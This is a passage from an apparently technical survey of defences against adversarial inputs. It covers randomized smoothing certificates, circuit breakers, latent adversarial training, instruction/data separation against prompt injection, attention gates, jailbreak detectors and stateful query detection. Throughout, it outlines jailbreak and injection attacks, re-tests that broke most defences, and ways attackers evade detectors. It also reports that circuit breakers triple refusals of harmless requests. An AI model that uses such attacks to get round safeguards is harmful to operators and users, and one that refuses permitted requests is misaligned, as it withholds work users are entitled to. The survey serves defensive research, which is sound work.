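Two more recent studies reran the same method and tried to improve it. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) used a second smoothed network to set the noise level for each image, since some images tolerate more noise than others. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) noticed that denoised images differ from the clean ones the classifier was trained on. They searched for noise that makes this difference especially harmful and fine-tuned the classifier on the resulting images. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet.

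| Method and source | Classifier's weights | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser, best of three noise levels (Carlini and colleagues) | Unchanged | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Diffusion denoiser, $\sigma = 0.5$ (Sun and colleagues) | Unchanged | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Noise level chosen per image (Sun and colleagues) | Unchanged | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
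| Diffusion denoiser, smaller classifier (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | Unchanged | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% |
| The same, trained on harmful noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | Fine-tuned | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

The second row contains a zero because 10,000 sampled copies with $\sigma = 0.5$ can't certify a radius above 1.60. Choosing the noise level for each image avoids this limit but certifies fewer images at the smaller radii. Fine-tuning seems to help, although Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so chance could shift each of their figures by four or five points. I see no clear progress since 2022 in these results for an owner who leaves the weights unchanged.

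Certified accuracy is also well below accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, Carlini and colleagues certified 63.0 percent accuracy with an unchanged classifier, and Sun and colleagues certified 57.0 percent. The leading adversarially trained model kept 87.3 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radius. Its true robust accuracy may be lower than this figure, while the smoothed models may be more robust than their certified accuracy shows.

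Computing these certificates is slow. Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds per small CIFAR-10 picture with a fixed noise level and 23 seconds with their own method. For ImageNet, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports 25.6 minutes per picture with a diffusion denoiser and 3.0 minutes with plain smoothing. *DensePure* (2022), which denoises each picture repeatedly and takes a vote, needed 36.5 minutes. *RRISE* (2026) concludes that the sampling makes certificates hard to use when answers are needed quickly.

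Attempts to avoid this drawback introduce others. Emmanouilidis and colleagues fine-tuned a FARE encoder and derived a certificate from how fast its output can change near each image. They report 78.2 percent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5. The proof needs an upper limit on that rate, but they used an estimate. If the estimate is too low, the certified radius is too large, so their figures aren't proven in the way that smoothing's are.

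Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most certificates with a faster test, which they calibrate on a set of ordinary images. At the small radius of 0.14, full smoothing certified 70.1 percent of ImageNet images, using 2,000 runs of the network per image. With the faster test, 56.1 percent passed, using 51 runs per image, 50 of them for the majority vote. The test guarantees that, on average, at most 5 percent of future inputs will pass even though an attacker has changed their label. This assumes that the original images come from the same source as the calibration set. An attacker who can choose which image to alter may look for those on which the test fails.

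In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) train networks of one to two billion parameters whose output can never change by more than the input does. The certificates require no sampling and have no failure probability, but the method needs its own architecture and training, so it can't protect an existing model.

### Changes outside the budget

A Euclidean certificate guarantees little under the $\ell_\infty$ budgets used to measure most robust accuracies. An attacker who changes all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by 4/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 6.1. A certified radius of 1.16 covers a uniform change of only about 0.8/255 per value.

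*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other kinds of noise that can be used to certify regions of other shapes, and some methods prove $\ell_\infty$ robustness directly. But the $\ell_\infty$ results are much weaker than those at the smaller Euclidean budgets. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports 35.8 percent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 for its own specially trained network and 40.4 percent for an earlier one. Their clean accuracies were only 53.7 and 54.8 percent, respectively.

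Larger changes and semantic changes are even harder to certify. A 50-by-50-pixel sticker that shifts each colour value by half its range moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 43, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Turning an object around or repainting it can change even more pixels. Emmanouilidis and colleagues list such semantic attacks as an open problem for their certificates.

### Smoothing for text

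Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for text, because there is no letter slightly above "b". Researchers delete or replace random pieces instead. Suppose a filter classifies a message as harmful or harmless, and the operator deletes each word with probability $q$ before every vote. If an attacker replaces $k$ words, the original and altered messages look identical whenever all $k$ happen to disappear, which has probability $q^k$. The share of votes for any label can therefore change by at most $1-q^k$, and the majority is safe if

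$$p_A - (1-q^k) > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $p_A = 0.95$, this covers five replaced words but not six. The filter has to give the right answer 95 percent of the time while seeing only about a tenth of the message. *AdaptDel* (2025) makes the deletion rate adjustable. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) also removes parts of the text at random, but it keeps the operator's fixed instructions intact because a language model needs them to work properly.

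These guarantees hold against any attacker who changes no more than a set number of words in a message. Few jailbreaks stay within that limit, because they aren't small changes to existing text.

SmoothLLM, a well-known defence for language models, has a different sort of guarantee. It sends the model $N$ copies of a prompt with random characters changed and follows the majority of the responses. If each altered copy fails as a jailbreak with probability $\beta$, independently of the others, the defence succeeds with probability

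$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\beta^t(1-\beta)^{N-t}.$$

If each of five copies independently has probability $\beta = 0.8$ of no longer working as a jailbreak, a majority vote blocks the attack with probability 94 percent. If $\beta$ is 0.4, the probability is only 32 percent, so voting is worse than using a single copy when most copies still work as jailbreaks.

The formal statement in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calculates $\beta$ by assuming that the attacker's added text stops working once $k$ or more of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this assumption with two kinds of attack and found that success rates fell gradually instead of dropping to zero. It uses a weaker assumption, that changing $k$ or more characters makes the attack fail with at least a stated probability.

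That is more realistic, but it is still an assumption about the attack, whereas Cohen's theorem for images assumes only that the attack stays within the budget. An attacker who knows of SmoothLLM can look for wording that survives a few typing errors, as ordinary prose usually does, and the measured failure rates then no longer apply. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general and reports that its own version is effective against adaptive attacks. Such tests are useful, but they cover only the attacks that were tried and do not prove that the defence resists others.

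### Is the certified threat the real one?

An attacker has no reason to keep changes to an image small in Euclidean distance. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, add a border or photograph it off a screen, and no certificate in the table covers any of these changes. On this view, certificates solve a problem that researchers chose because they could do the mathematics.

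A model that must withstand everything a real attacker might do must also withstand small changes such as faint noise, so robustness to them is necessary even if it isn't sufficient. That doesn't show that a certificate reduces harm, because an attacker will use an easier attack if one remains available. Certificates are most valuable where something else keeps changes small, such as a person who rejects visibly altered pictures.

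A valid certificate holds against any attack within its perturbation budget, including attacks invented later, so certified accuracy can't collapse there as the robust accuracy of k-winners-take-all did. This is a real advantage after so many broken defences, and image classifiers can now be certified unchanged, without any training. But certification lowers clean accuracy by several points, takes thousands of runs per certified picture, and protects only against changes up to a size that many attackers can easily exceed. I would use it for a few high-stakes decisions about images, but not for every query to a busy service.

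## Changing the weights and input layers of language models

Certificates for text cover only a few changed words, so developers have also tried changing the language model itself to withstand adversarial text, however it is worded.

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its input layer looks up each token's embedding, which is a list of numbers. Dozens of further layers update these lists, and the model predicts the next token from the result. The lists at any layer in between are the model's internal representations of the text.

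The part of the model a developer should change depends on the attack. In a jailbreak, the attacker asks for content that the model shouldn't give anyone, so the defences adjust the weights to make such content hard to produce. In a prompt injection, the attacker may ask for something harmless in itself, such as sending an email, which is fine if the user wants it sent but not if the request came from a web page. The model then has to keep track of where each piece of text came from, and several defences change the input layer to make this easier.

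### Circuit breakers

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests. But an attacker who gets past the refusal can often get the whole answer, because the training leaves the model's ability to write it intact. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disrupt that ability. They reasoned that attackers can get the same harmful answer with countless inputs, but that the model's representations while writing it don't depend on which input the attacker used.

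The method needs two sets of text. The harmful set consists of harmful requests with compliant answers, both written by an uncensored language model. The retained set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. One of the two models they altered, Llama 3 8B, already refused most harmful requests, so its representations of those requests would have represented refusal. For this model they removed requests from the harmful set and kept the answers. They also added refusals to the retained set so that the model wouldn't unlearn them.

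During training, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same text as the altered one. Write $r_0(x)$ for the original model's representation of a text $x$ and $r(x)$ for the altered model's. With $x_s$ from the harmful set and $x_r$ from the retained set, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{harm}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(r(x_s),\, r_0(x_s))\big), \qquad L_{\text{keep}} = \|r(x_r) - r_0(x_r)\|_2.$$

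The first loss falls as the representation of harmful text turns away from its original direction. Suppose the original representation is $(3, 4)$. Changing it to $(6, 8)$ leaves the loss at 1, because only the length is different. Changing it to $(4, -3)$, at right angles to the original, brings the loss to 0. Turning it further doesn't lower the loss, which can't go below 0. The later layers learned to continue harmful text from the original direction, and the hope is that the new direction makes them produce nonsense or a refusal instead. The second loss penalizes any change to the representations of retained text.

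At step $t$ of $T$, training minimizes

$$L = \alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)L_{\text{harm}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{keep}}.$$

For Llama 3, $\alpha$ was 10 and $T$ was 150. The weight on the loss that disrupts harmful representations therefore fell from 10 to 5 during training, while the weight on the loss that preserves the other representations rose from 0 to 5. Zou and colleagues applied the disruption loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained only small matrices added to the first 21 layers. Training took 20 minutes on one graphics chip.

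The table gives the share of harmful requests each model complied with, followed by measures of ordinary usefulness. The adversarially trained Mistral model, R2D2, was trained against GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for text to add to a request.

| | Mistral 7B | Mistral, R2D2 | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
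| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Attacker supplies embeddings directly | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Conversation score (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Knowledge and reasoning score | 65.4 | 61.2 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
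| Harmless requests refused | 2.0% | 10.6% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

R2D2 does better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack it trained on, and slightly better against requests translated into other languages. It does worse in the other eight tests and loses more capability. Circuit breakers hardly change the two capability scores, but Llama 3 refuses almost three times as many harmless requests with them as without. Their protection also depends on which harmful examples are used in training. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm and tested on another, the protection was better the more closely the two categories were related.

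The method can only suppress content that is harmful regardless of who asks for it. Zou and colleagues point out that it can't protect an image classifier, because no label is harmful in itself. It is also a poor fit for most prompt injections, because the actions they request aren't harmful in themselves.

### Disturbing the activations, and editing a few layers

Circuit breakers train on a fixed collection of text. Latent adversarial training searches for a new worst case at each step, as adversarial training does for images, but it disturbs the internal representations instead of the input. Representations are lists of numbers, so a gradient search works on them directly, whereas words can change only in jumps. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the objective as

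$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|_2 < 6}\; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big) - L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \tilde y\big).$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the representation of prompt $x$ at a chosen layer and $g_\theta$ is the rest of the model. The inner step searches for a disturbance $\delta$ that makes the harmful answer $\tilde y$ likely and the harmless answer $y$ unlikely. The outer step adjusts the weights to achieve the opposite. In that study, each search took 16 steps and disturbed the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, and training ran for 500 rounds.

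*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) added the technique to ordinary refusal training of Llama 2 7B and tested it with six kinds of jailbreak. It reported better resistance than R2D2 with far less computation, and every training run finished in under 12 hours. But the limit of 6 on the size of the disturbance has no clear meaning in terms of text, because some disturbances within the limit correspond to no possible prompt, and some prompts may move the representation much further than the limit allows.

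A variant uses a more targeted disturbance. Researchers had found that refusals depend on particular features of a model's representations, and that jailbreaks often work by suppressing those features. During training, *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) removes these features from the representations of harmful requests and teaches the model to refuse without them.

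Other defences retrain only selected layers. In 2024 Wei Zhao and others located a few early layers that were critical for safe answers, retrained those and some others, and reported fewer successful jailbreaks with little effect on harmless prompts. Zou and colleagues edited a model that also takes images as input, placing their added matrices in layers 14 to 16 of its language model and leaving the image encoder unchanged. Under a white-box attack that could change the images by up to 32/255, the model complied with 14.3 percent of harmful requests, down from 91.0 percent before the edit. The edited model scored within half a point of the original on two tests of image understanding, so this edit did less measurable harm than the image-model edits that Brown and colleagues studied.

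### Marking each token as instruction or data

A standard language model gives the word "delete" the same embedding whether the user typed it or a stranger put it in a web page. Developers usually mark the difference with special tokens before and after each part of the input. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such markers useful practice but not a hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that embed instructions and data in the same way and don't enforce a separation between them.

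Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, put the mark on every token. They distinguish four roles: system instructions, the user's instructions, data from third parties, and the model's own output. The model learns one vector per role and adds it to the embedding of each token with that role:

$$e_m = E^{\text{tok}}[x_m] + E^{\text{seg}}[h_m],$$

where $x_m$ is the $m$-th token and $h_m$ its role. This needs only four extra vectors, and the signal doesn't fade over a long document, as it might with a marker many pages back. In their experiments, the share of injections that the model resisted rose by up to 15.75 points on average.

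*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens by a fixed 90 degrees, which adds no learned parameters. The rotation takes the numbers in an embedding two at a time and replaces each pair $(a, b)$ with $(-b, a)$. For example, a token whose embedding begins $(3, 1)` as an instruction begins $(-1, 3)$ as data. The rotated embedding has the same length as the original and is at right angles to it. The software around the model labels each token as instruction or data according to where the text came from, so an attacker can't change a token's label by imitating a marker.

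The rotation alone would only disrupt a model that was not trained with it, so Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions with data, none containing an attack. On average, injections succeeded against these models 4.9 percent of the time on one test and 28.1 percent on another, compared with 14.7 and 45.6 percent for models that had markers and an explanatory prompt. On the second test, the reduction ranged from almost none for Llama 2 7B to 39 percentage points for Qwen3 8B.

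To test whether the rotation itself was responsible, they gave the injected words instruction embeddings and kept the rest of the input the same. The ASIDE model then carried out the injection almost twice as often.

In the same experiments, the added vectors of Wu and colleagues gave hardly any benefit. Zverev and colleagues could tell instructions from data perfectly in the first layers of the models with these vectors, but in later layers they could do so no better than in ordinary models. The two studies shared two models but used partly different training data, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, a model can receive a perfect label for every token and make little use of it.

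### Training the model to respect a marker

StruQ and its successors rely mainly on training and do not change the embeddings. *StruQ* (2024) uses a program to put the instructions and the data into separate marked sections before they reach the model. It trains the model on examples in this format, including some where the data contains an instruction that the model should ignore. *SecAlign* (2024) shows the model both a right and a wrong answer to each training example, instead of only a right one.

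*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) refined the recipe for models that use tools:

1. Take an instruction with its data, and a second instruction from elsewhere in the collection.
2. Insert the second instruction at a random place in the data.
3. Let the original model answer each instruction separately. The answer to the user's instruction is the preferred one, $y_w$, and the answer to the injected instruction is the rejected one, $y_l$.
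4. Train the model to favour $y_w$ over $y_l$ when it reads the combined text $x$.

The last step uses direct preference optimization, which minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

$\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the trained and original models give an answer, $\sigma$ maps its argument to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely, and the rejected answer less likely, than under the original model. Because the original model wrote both answers, training puts little pressure on the model to change its style or knowledge. The trained model runs as fast as the original.

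Like StruQ and Meta SecAlign, ASIDE retrains the model's weights, but its training never includes an attack. ASIDE uses embeddings to separate instructions from data, whereas StruQ and Meta SecAlign have to teach the model, through examples of attacks, not to follow instructions in text between certain markers.

### The re-tests and the defenders' answers

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the test in which the attacker supplies embeddings directly. They succeeded 100 percent of the time against both models, compared with the 15.7 and 9.6 percent that Zou and colleagues had measured. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, beat all twelve defences they chose, most with success rates above 90 percent. They succeeded 100 percent of the time against circuit breakers, 96 percent of the time against Meta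 SecAlign, and in every case they tried against StruQ.

The first result is narrow because only someone who runs the model can feed it embeddings. Schwinn and Geisler note that the same attack also succeeded every time against three other open models, and they take their result mainly as a warning that high robustness under such a test is suspicious. The second result is more serious because the attackers used text, as a real attacker would.

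Meta SecAlign had let through only 2 percent of a fixed set of injections. Nasr and colleagues attribute the gap to how these defences were trained. Training on attacks prepared in advance has failed repeatedly for images, whereas adversarial training has had some success. *SecAlign* had already proposed a similar approach, creating fresh injections against the model at every stage of fine-tuning. It also described its method as not a standalone solution and as offering no protection against jailbreaks. *StruQ* had more confidently described its models as secure against a wide class of injections written by people, including adaptive ones.

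Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations, but that doesn't explain the difference in results, because the tests that broke circuit breakers used the same collection of harmful requests as their own tests. Zou and colleagues released their code and models and helped Schwinn and Geisler with the re-test, which made the error quick to find.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how much effort it took. We therefore can't tell from the 96 percent success rate against Meta SecAlign whether the defence made attacks take ten times as much effort or no more at all. Nasr and colleagues also warn that their figures can't be used to rank the defences, since the tests differed.

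### Gates on attention

The most detailed comparison of costs comes from a newer defence. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, leave every original weight in place and control how information flows from untrusted text to the rest. A language model's layers contain attention heads, each of which sets how much a token's new representation draws on every earlier token. Shilov and colleagues add a learned gate to each head for each combination of trusted text, untrusted text and formatting tokens:

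$$\tilde a = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + \log\sigma(g)\right).$$

The first term inside the brackets is the head's ordinary score for each earlier token, and softmax turns these scores into shares that sum to 1. Adding $\log\sigma(g)$ to a token's score multiplies its share by $\sigma(g)$, a number between 0 and 1, before the shares are rescaled to sum to 1. For example, if a head would otherwise split its attention equally between a user's request and an injected one, a gate of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text changes the split to 91 and 9 percent. Other heads can still attend to the untrusted text, so the model can still summarize it.

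Llama 3.3 70B needs 46,080 of these gate values, compared with 349 million trained numbers for SecAlign. Shilov and colleagues trained both defences on the same examples and attacked them with language models they had trained to write injections. The table gives the best attacker's success rate. The last row gives accuracy on difficult exam questions when the prompt begins with five solved examples.

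| | GPT-OSS 20B | with SecAlign | with gates | Llama 3.3 70B | with SecAlign | with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed injections | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 5% | 0% |
| Best trained attacker | 97% | 85% | 10% | 99% | 82% | 1% |
| Exam questions | 68.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 56.3% | 16.1% | 54.8% |

The undefended GPT-OSS resisted every fixed injection but almost no adaptive ones, so the fixed test couldn't have shown whether any defence helped. The best attacker succeeded 36 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's own models without this defence, and less often against the gated open models.

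The figures of 10 and 1 percent are probably too low. Attackers trained against the gated models did worse on those models than attackers trained against SecAlign, even though an attack built for a defence should do at least as well against it as one built for a different defence. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the attacker learned little because it almost never succeeded during training, so a better training method might raise the figures considerably. With white-box access, their attack succeeded on half of the examples even with gates, although it needed roughly three times as much computation as without them.

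The last row of the table shows harm that SecAlign's usual tests had missed. The retrained Llama model often answered one of the solved examples instead of the final question. On a test with emails, it also called tools when the user had asked only for a summary, and 12.7 percent of injections succeeded, compared with 2.1 percent on the undefended model. ASIDE did even worse on GPT-OSS. The model lost almost all ability to use tools, and its accuracy on the exam questions fell to 52.1 percent. Three of ASIDE's inventors worked on this comparison, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain these results.

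Adding gates also made the models worse at some tasks. On one of four tests of tool use, the gated Llama model completed 18.3 percent of tasks when it was not under attack, down from 33.7 percent. The gated GPT-OSS model reported 3.1 percent of injections to the user, down from 11.0 percent.

### Reading the representations

JBShield tries to detect jailbreaks without changing the model's weights. It checks a prompt's representations for two signals, one associated with harmful content and one with jailbreaks, and flags the prompt only if both are strong. Its developers had reported no successful attacks in some settings, but Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, reached success rates of up to 53.4 percent in their main tests. That figure covers only the 88 of 100 requests for which their attack produced a finished prompt, and the rate over all 100 is 47 percent.

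They then built a replacement, RTV, which avoids depending on a single layer. It measures how closely a prompt's representations align with the direction linked to refusal, at three layers and the last five tokens. The result is a list $f$ of 15 numbers. From 100 harmless and 100 openly harmful prompts, Derya and Sunar computed the usual values $\mu$ and their spread $\Sigma$ for each group, and they measure a new prompt's distance from each group as

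$$d = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu)}.$$

Dividing by the spread gives more weight to deviations where the group's values vary little. RTV flags a prompt that is far from both groups. It lets openly harmful requests through because the model itself should refuse them.

When set to flag 5 percent of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had beaten JBShield. An attack designed against RTV succeeded on 7 percent of requests and took 13 times as many search steps. Derya and Sunar explain that the attacker has to suppress the refusal signal to get an answer but imitate the signal's normal value to escape detection.

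But their adaptive attack searched for strings of text to add, and other kinds of jailbreak may avoid this conflict. RTV caught only 58 percent of prompts from PAIR, an attack that uses a language model to write natural-sounding requests, while JBShield caught 77 percent. Derya and Sunar tested one model. A threshold that flags one ordinary prompt in twenty would also be hard to accept in a busy service.

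### What partial protection is worth

No defence here stops a determined attacker, but a lower success rate can still prevent a lot of harm. If someone sends the same kind of injected email to a million people whose assistants read their mail, cutting the success rate from 97 to 10 percent spares about 90 percent of the victims. The sender doesn't know which assistant each person uses and may never learn why an attempt failed.

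The same 10 percent attack success rate offers much less protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, seven attempts would give the attacker better than even odds of succeeding at least once. At 1 percent, it would take 69 attempts. Jailbreak attempts can usually be repeated like this, because the user sees every answer and needs only one that works.

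A threefold rise in computation barely hinders an attacker who has the weights. The white-box attack on the gated GPT-OSS model needed at most about $6 \times 10^{16}$ operations to reach a 50 percent success rate. A modern data-centre chip performs between $10^{14}$ and $10^{15}$ operations a second, so the attack would take a few minutes. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of ordinary chips can beat it in a day.

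Releasing the weights also affects jailbreaks and prompt injection differently. Someone who wants harmful answers from an open model can remove its circuit breakers by further training, or use the original version without them. An attacker writing a prompt injection can study an open model in private, but the victim's copy keeps its gates or rotated embeddings because the victim has no reason to remove them.

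Separating instructions from data also has a limit that better training won't remove, because people sometimes want a model to follow instructions it finds, such as the installation steps for a piece of software. Shilov and colleagues accept that strict separation suits only text that the model should treat purely as information, and they leave the operator to specify which sources those are. An operator can easily put incoming mail in that category when the task is to summarise it, and a defence that cuts successful injections from 97 to 10 percent is worth having there even if the true remaining rate is two or three times higher. For jailbreaks of a hosted model, the main benefit may be that attackers fail more often before they succeed, which gives an operator who monitors users across requests more chances to notice them.

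## Detecting an attack from a series of similar queries

An operator who hosts a model receives every query an attacker sends, including the hundreds or thousands that fail before one succeeds. Stateful detection compares each new query with earlier ones to judge whether someone is searching for an adversarial input. Most of the research is on image classifiers.

A stateful detector checks the content of a series of queries and can act before the model answers. A stateless detector judges whether a single input is adversarial. A rate limit caps the number of queries a user may send, whatever they contain, so it treats a harmless customer who sends many queries like an attacker. Ordinary logging keeps a record for someone to read later, perhaps after the attack has succeeded. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) also distinguishes rate limits from checks on the content of a series.

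Practitioners also treat these as separate measures. The OWASP AI Exchange, an open guide to AI security, lists rate limiting and usage monitoring as different controls, and covers suspicious series of inputs separately from single suspicious inputs.

### Why single inputs are hard to judge

Suppose a model can either label an image or reject it. Call it robust on an image at budget $\varepsilon$ if it labels the unaltered image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within $\varepsilon$. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with such a model could build an ordinary classifier, one that never rejects, with the same robust accuracy at $\varepsilon/2$. Given a possibly altered image $\hat x$, the new classifier works as follows:

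1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, find any image $x'$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ that the detector accepts, and return the label of $x'$.

If the detector is robust at 8/255, the attacker may move the original image by up to 4/255. The search in step 2 moves it by at most another 4/255, so $x'$ is still within 8/255 of the original, where the detector never accepts an image with the wrong label. A suitable $x'$ always exists, because the original image is within 4/255 of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it.

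Step 2 is far too slow for a deep network, so the result doesn't provide a usable classifier, but it helps identify implausible claims about detectors. One CIFAR-10 detector's published results implied a classifier with 75 percent robust accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 1.45, when the best known classifier reached 30 percent. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way, and 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Most had not been tested against an adaptive attack.

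A very slow classifier might conceivably be much more robust than a fast one, so this isn't a strict refutation. But the certified results fit the theorem well. One classifier had 39 percent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37 percent against perturbations up to twice that size.

The theorem covers detectors whose answer depends only on the image they are given. A stateful detector may accept an image at first and reject the same image after receiving fifty near-copies of it. If its store of past queries is empty, it accepts every image, including a finished adversarial one, so using it in Tramèr's construction would give back the original classifier. It can catch someone searching for an adversarial image even though it can't recognize one. The theorem neither limits how well this can work nor shows that it will work.

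### The parts of a detector

*Stateful* defences mostly share one design, which *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes in general form. A feature extractor $E$ turns each query into a short summary, such as an embedding or a set of hashes. A store $Q$ holds the summaries of past queries. In the simplest version, the detector flags a new query $x$ if

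$$\max_{q \in Q}\ \text{sim}\big(E(x), E(q)\big) > \tau,$$

which means that its similarity to at least one stored query exceeds the threshold $\tau$. The operator then responds, for example by refusing to answer or by closing the account.

Each part involves a tradeoff. An extractor that ignores small changes matches more of an attacker's queries, but also more harmless ones. A long history catches slower attacks but takes more storage and, with some methods, more time to search. A ban stops an account immediately, but it locks out a legitimate user if the flag was a mistake.

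### The 2019 detector

Chen and colleagues believed their detector was the first to use a history of queries against this kind of attack. They used a small neural network, the similarity encoder, to turn each image into 256 numbers. They chose this over comparing pixels directly because rotating a picture slightly changes many pixel values, and because keeping customers' pictures would take space and raise privacy concerns.

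They first trained the network to classify CIFAR-10 images, then replaced its last layer and trained it further with a contrastive loss:

$$L = \|e_i-e_p\|_2^2 + \max\big(0,\ m^2-\|e_j-e_n\|_2^2\big).$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_p$ are the embeddings of an image and of a rotated, shifted or otherwise altered copy of it, while $e_j$ and $e_n$ are the embeddings of two different images. Reducing the first term brings the embeddings of an image and its copy closer together. The second term separates the embeddings of different images until they are a distance $m$ apart. Chen and colleagues used $m=\sqrt{10}$, so two different images whose embeddings are at a squared distance of 4 add 6 to the loss, and two at a squared distance of 12 add nothing.

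The detector keeps a separate store of embeddings for each user. For every new query, it computes the mean distance to the 50 nearest embeddings in that user's store, and flags the query if the mean is below a threshold. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold to give the 0.1 percent false positive rate. Using more neighbours allowed a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, but the benefit levelled off at about 50. After a flag, the detector clears the store and the operator bans the user, either at once or after a random number of further queries. The random delay makes it harder for the attacker to tell which query the detector flagged.

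The following example uses invented embeddings with two numbers each, three neighbours instead of 50, and a threshold of 1. Each row shows a different user's latest query.

| User | Earlier queries | New query | Three nearest distances | Mean | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer with unrelated photographs | (0, 0), (6, 1), (2, 7) | (5, 4) | 3.16, 4.24, 6.40 | 4.60 | No |
| Attacker | (3.0, 5.0), (3.1, 5.0), (3.0, 5.2) | (3.1, 5.1) | 0.10, 0.14, 0.14 | 0.13 | Yes |
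| Customer who sends one photograph twice, slightly cropped | (0, 0), (6, 1), (2, 7), (5, 4) | (5.1, 4.0) | 0.10, 3.13, 4.31 | 2.52 | No |

The detector does not flag the last customer because it averages the distances to several neighbours. A detector that used only the nearest stored query would measure a distance of 0.10 and flag the cropped photograph.

Chen and colleagues ran two existing attacks against a classifier that returned only labels. Neither attack was designed to evade the detector. Each had to make the classifier return a chosen wrong label without changing any colour value by more than 5 percent of its range. NES, which estimates gradients from random points near the current image, needed 325,200 queries on average and caused 6,377 detections. The boundary attack, which follows the border between two labels, needed 14,720 queries and caused 288 detections.

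Both attacks succeeded every time because Chen and colleagues let them continue after each detection. The detector is meant to make attacks more expensive. If the attacker loses an account at each detection, producing one adversarial image takes hundreds or thousands of accounts, and each may require a working phone number or credit card.

These counts depend more on the length of the attacks than on the detector's sensitivity. The store is empty after each flag, so the detector can flag at most one query in 51, a limit that *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) also explains. The maximum is therefore about 6,376 flags for NES and 289 for the boundary attack, almost exactly what Chen and colleagues measured.

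Storing the embeddings was cheap. Each embedding takes 512 bytes at two bytes per number, so a customer who sent queries at the maximum rate Google's image service then allowed would fill 5.5 gigabytes in 100 hours. Chen and colleagues priced that much storage at 14 cents a month.

### Fingerprints in a shared store

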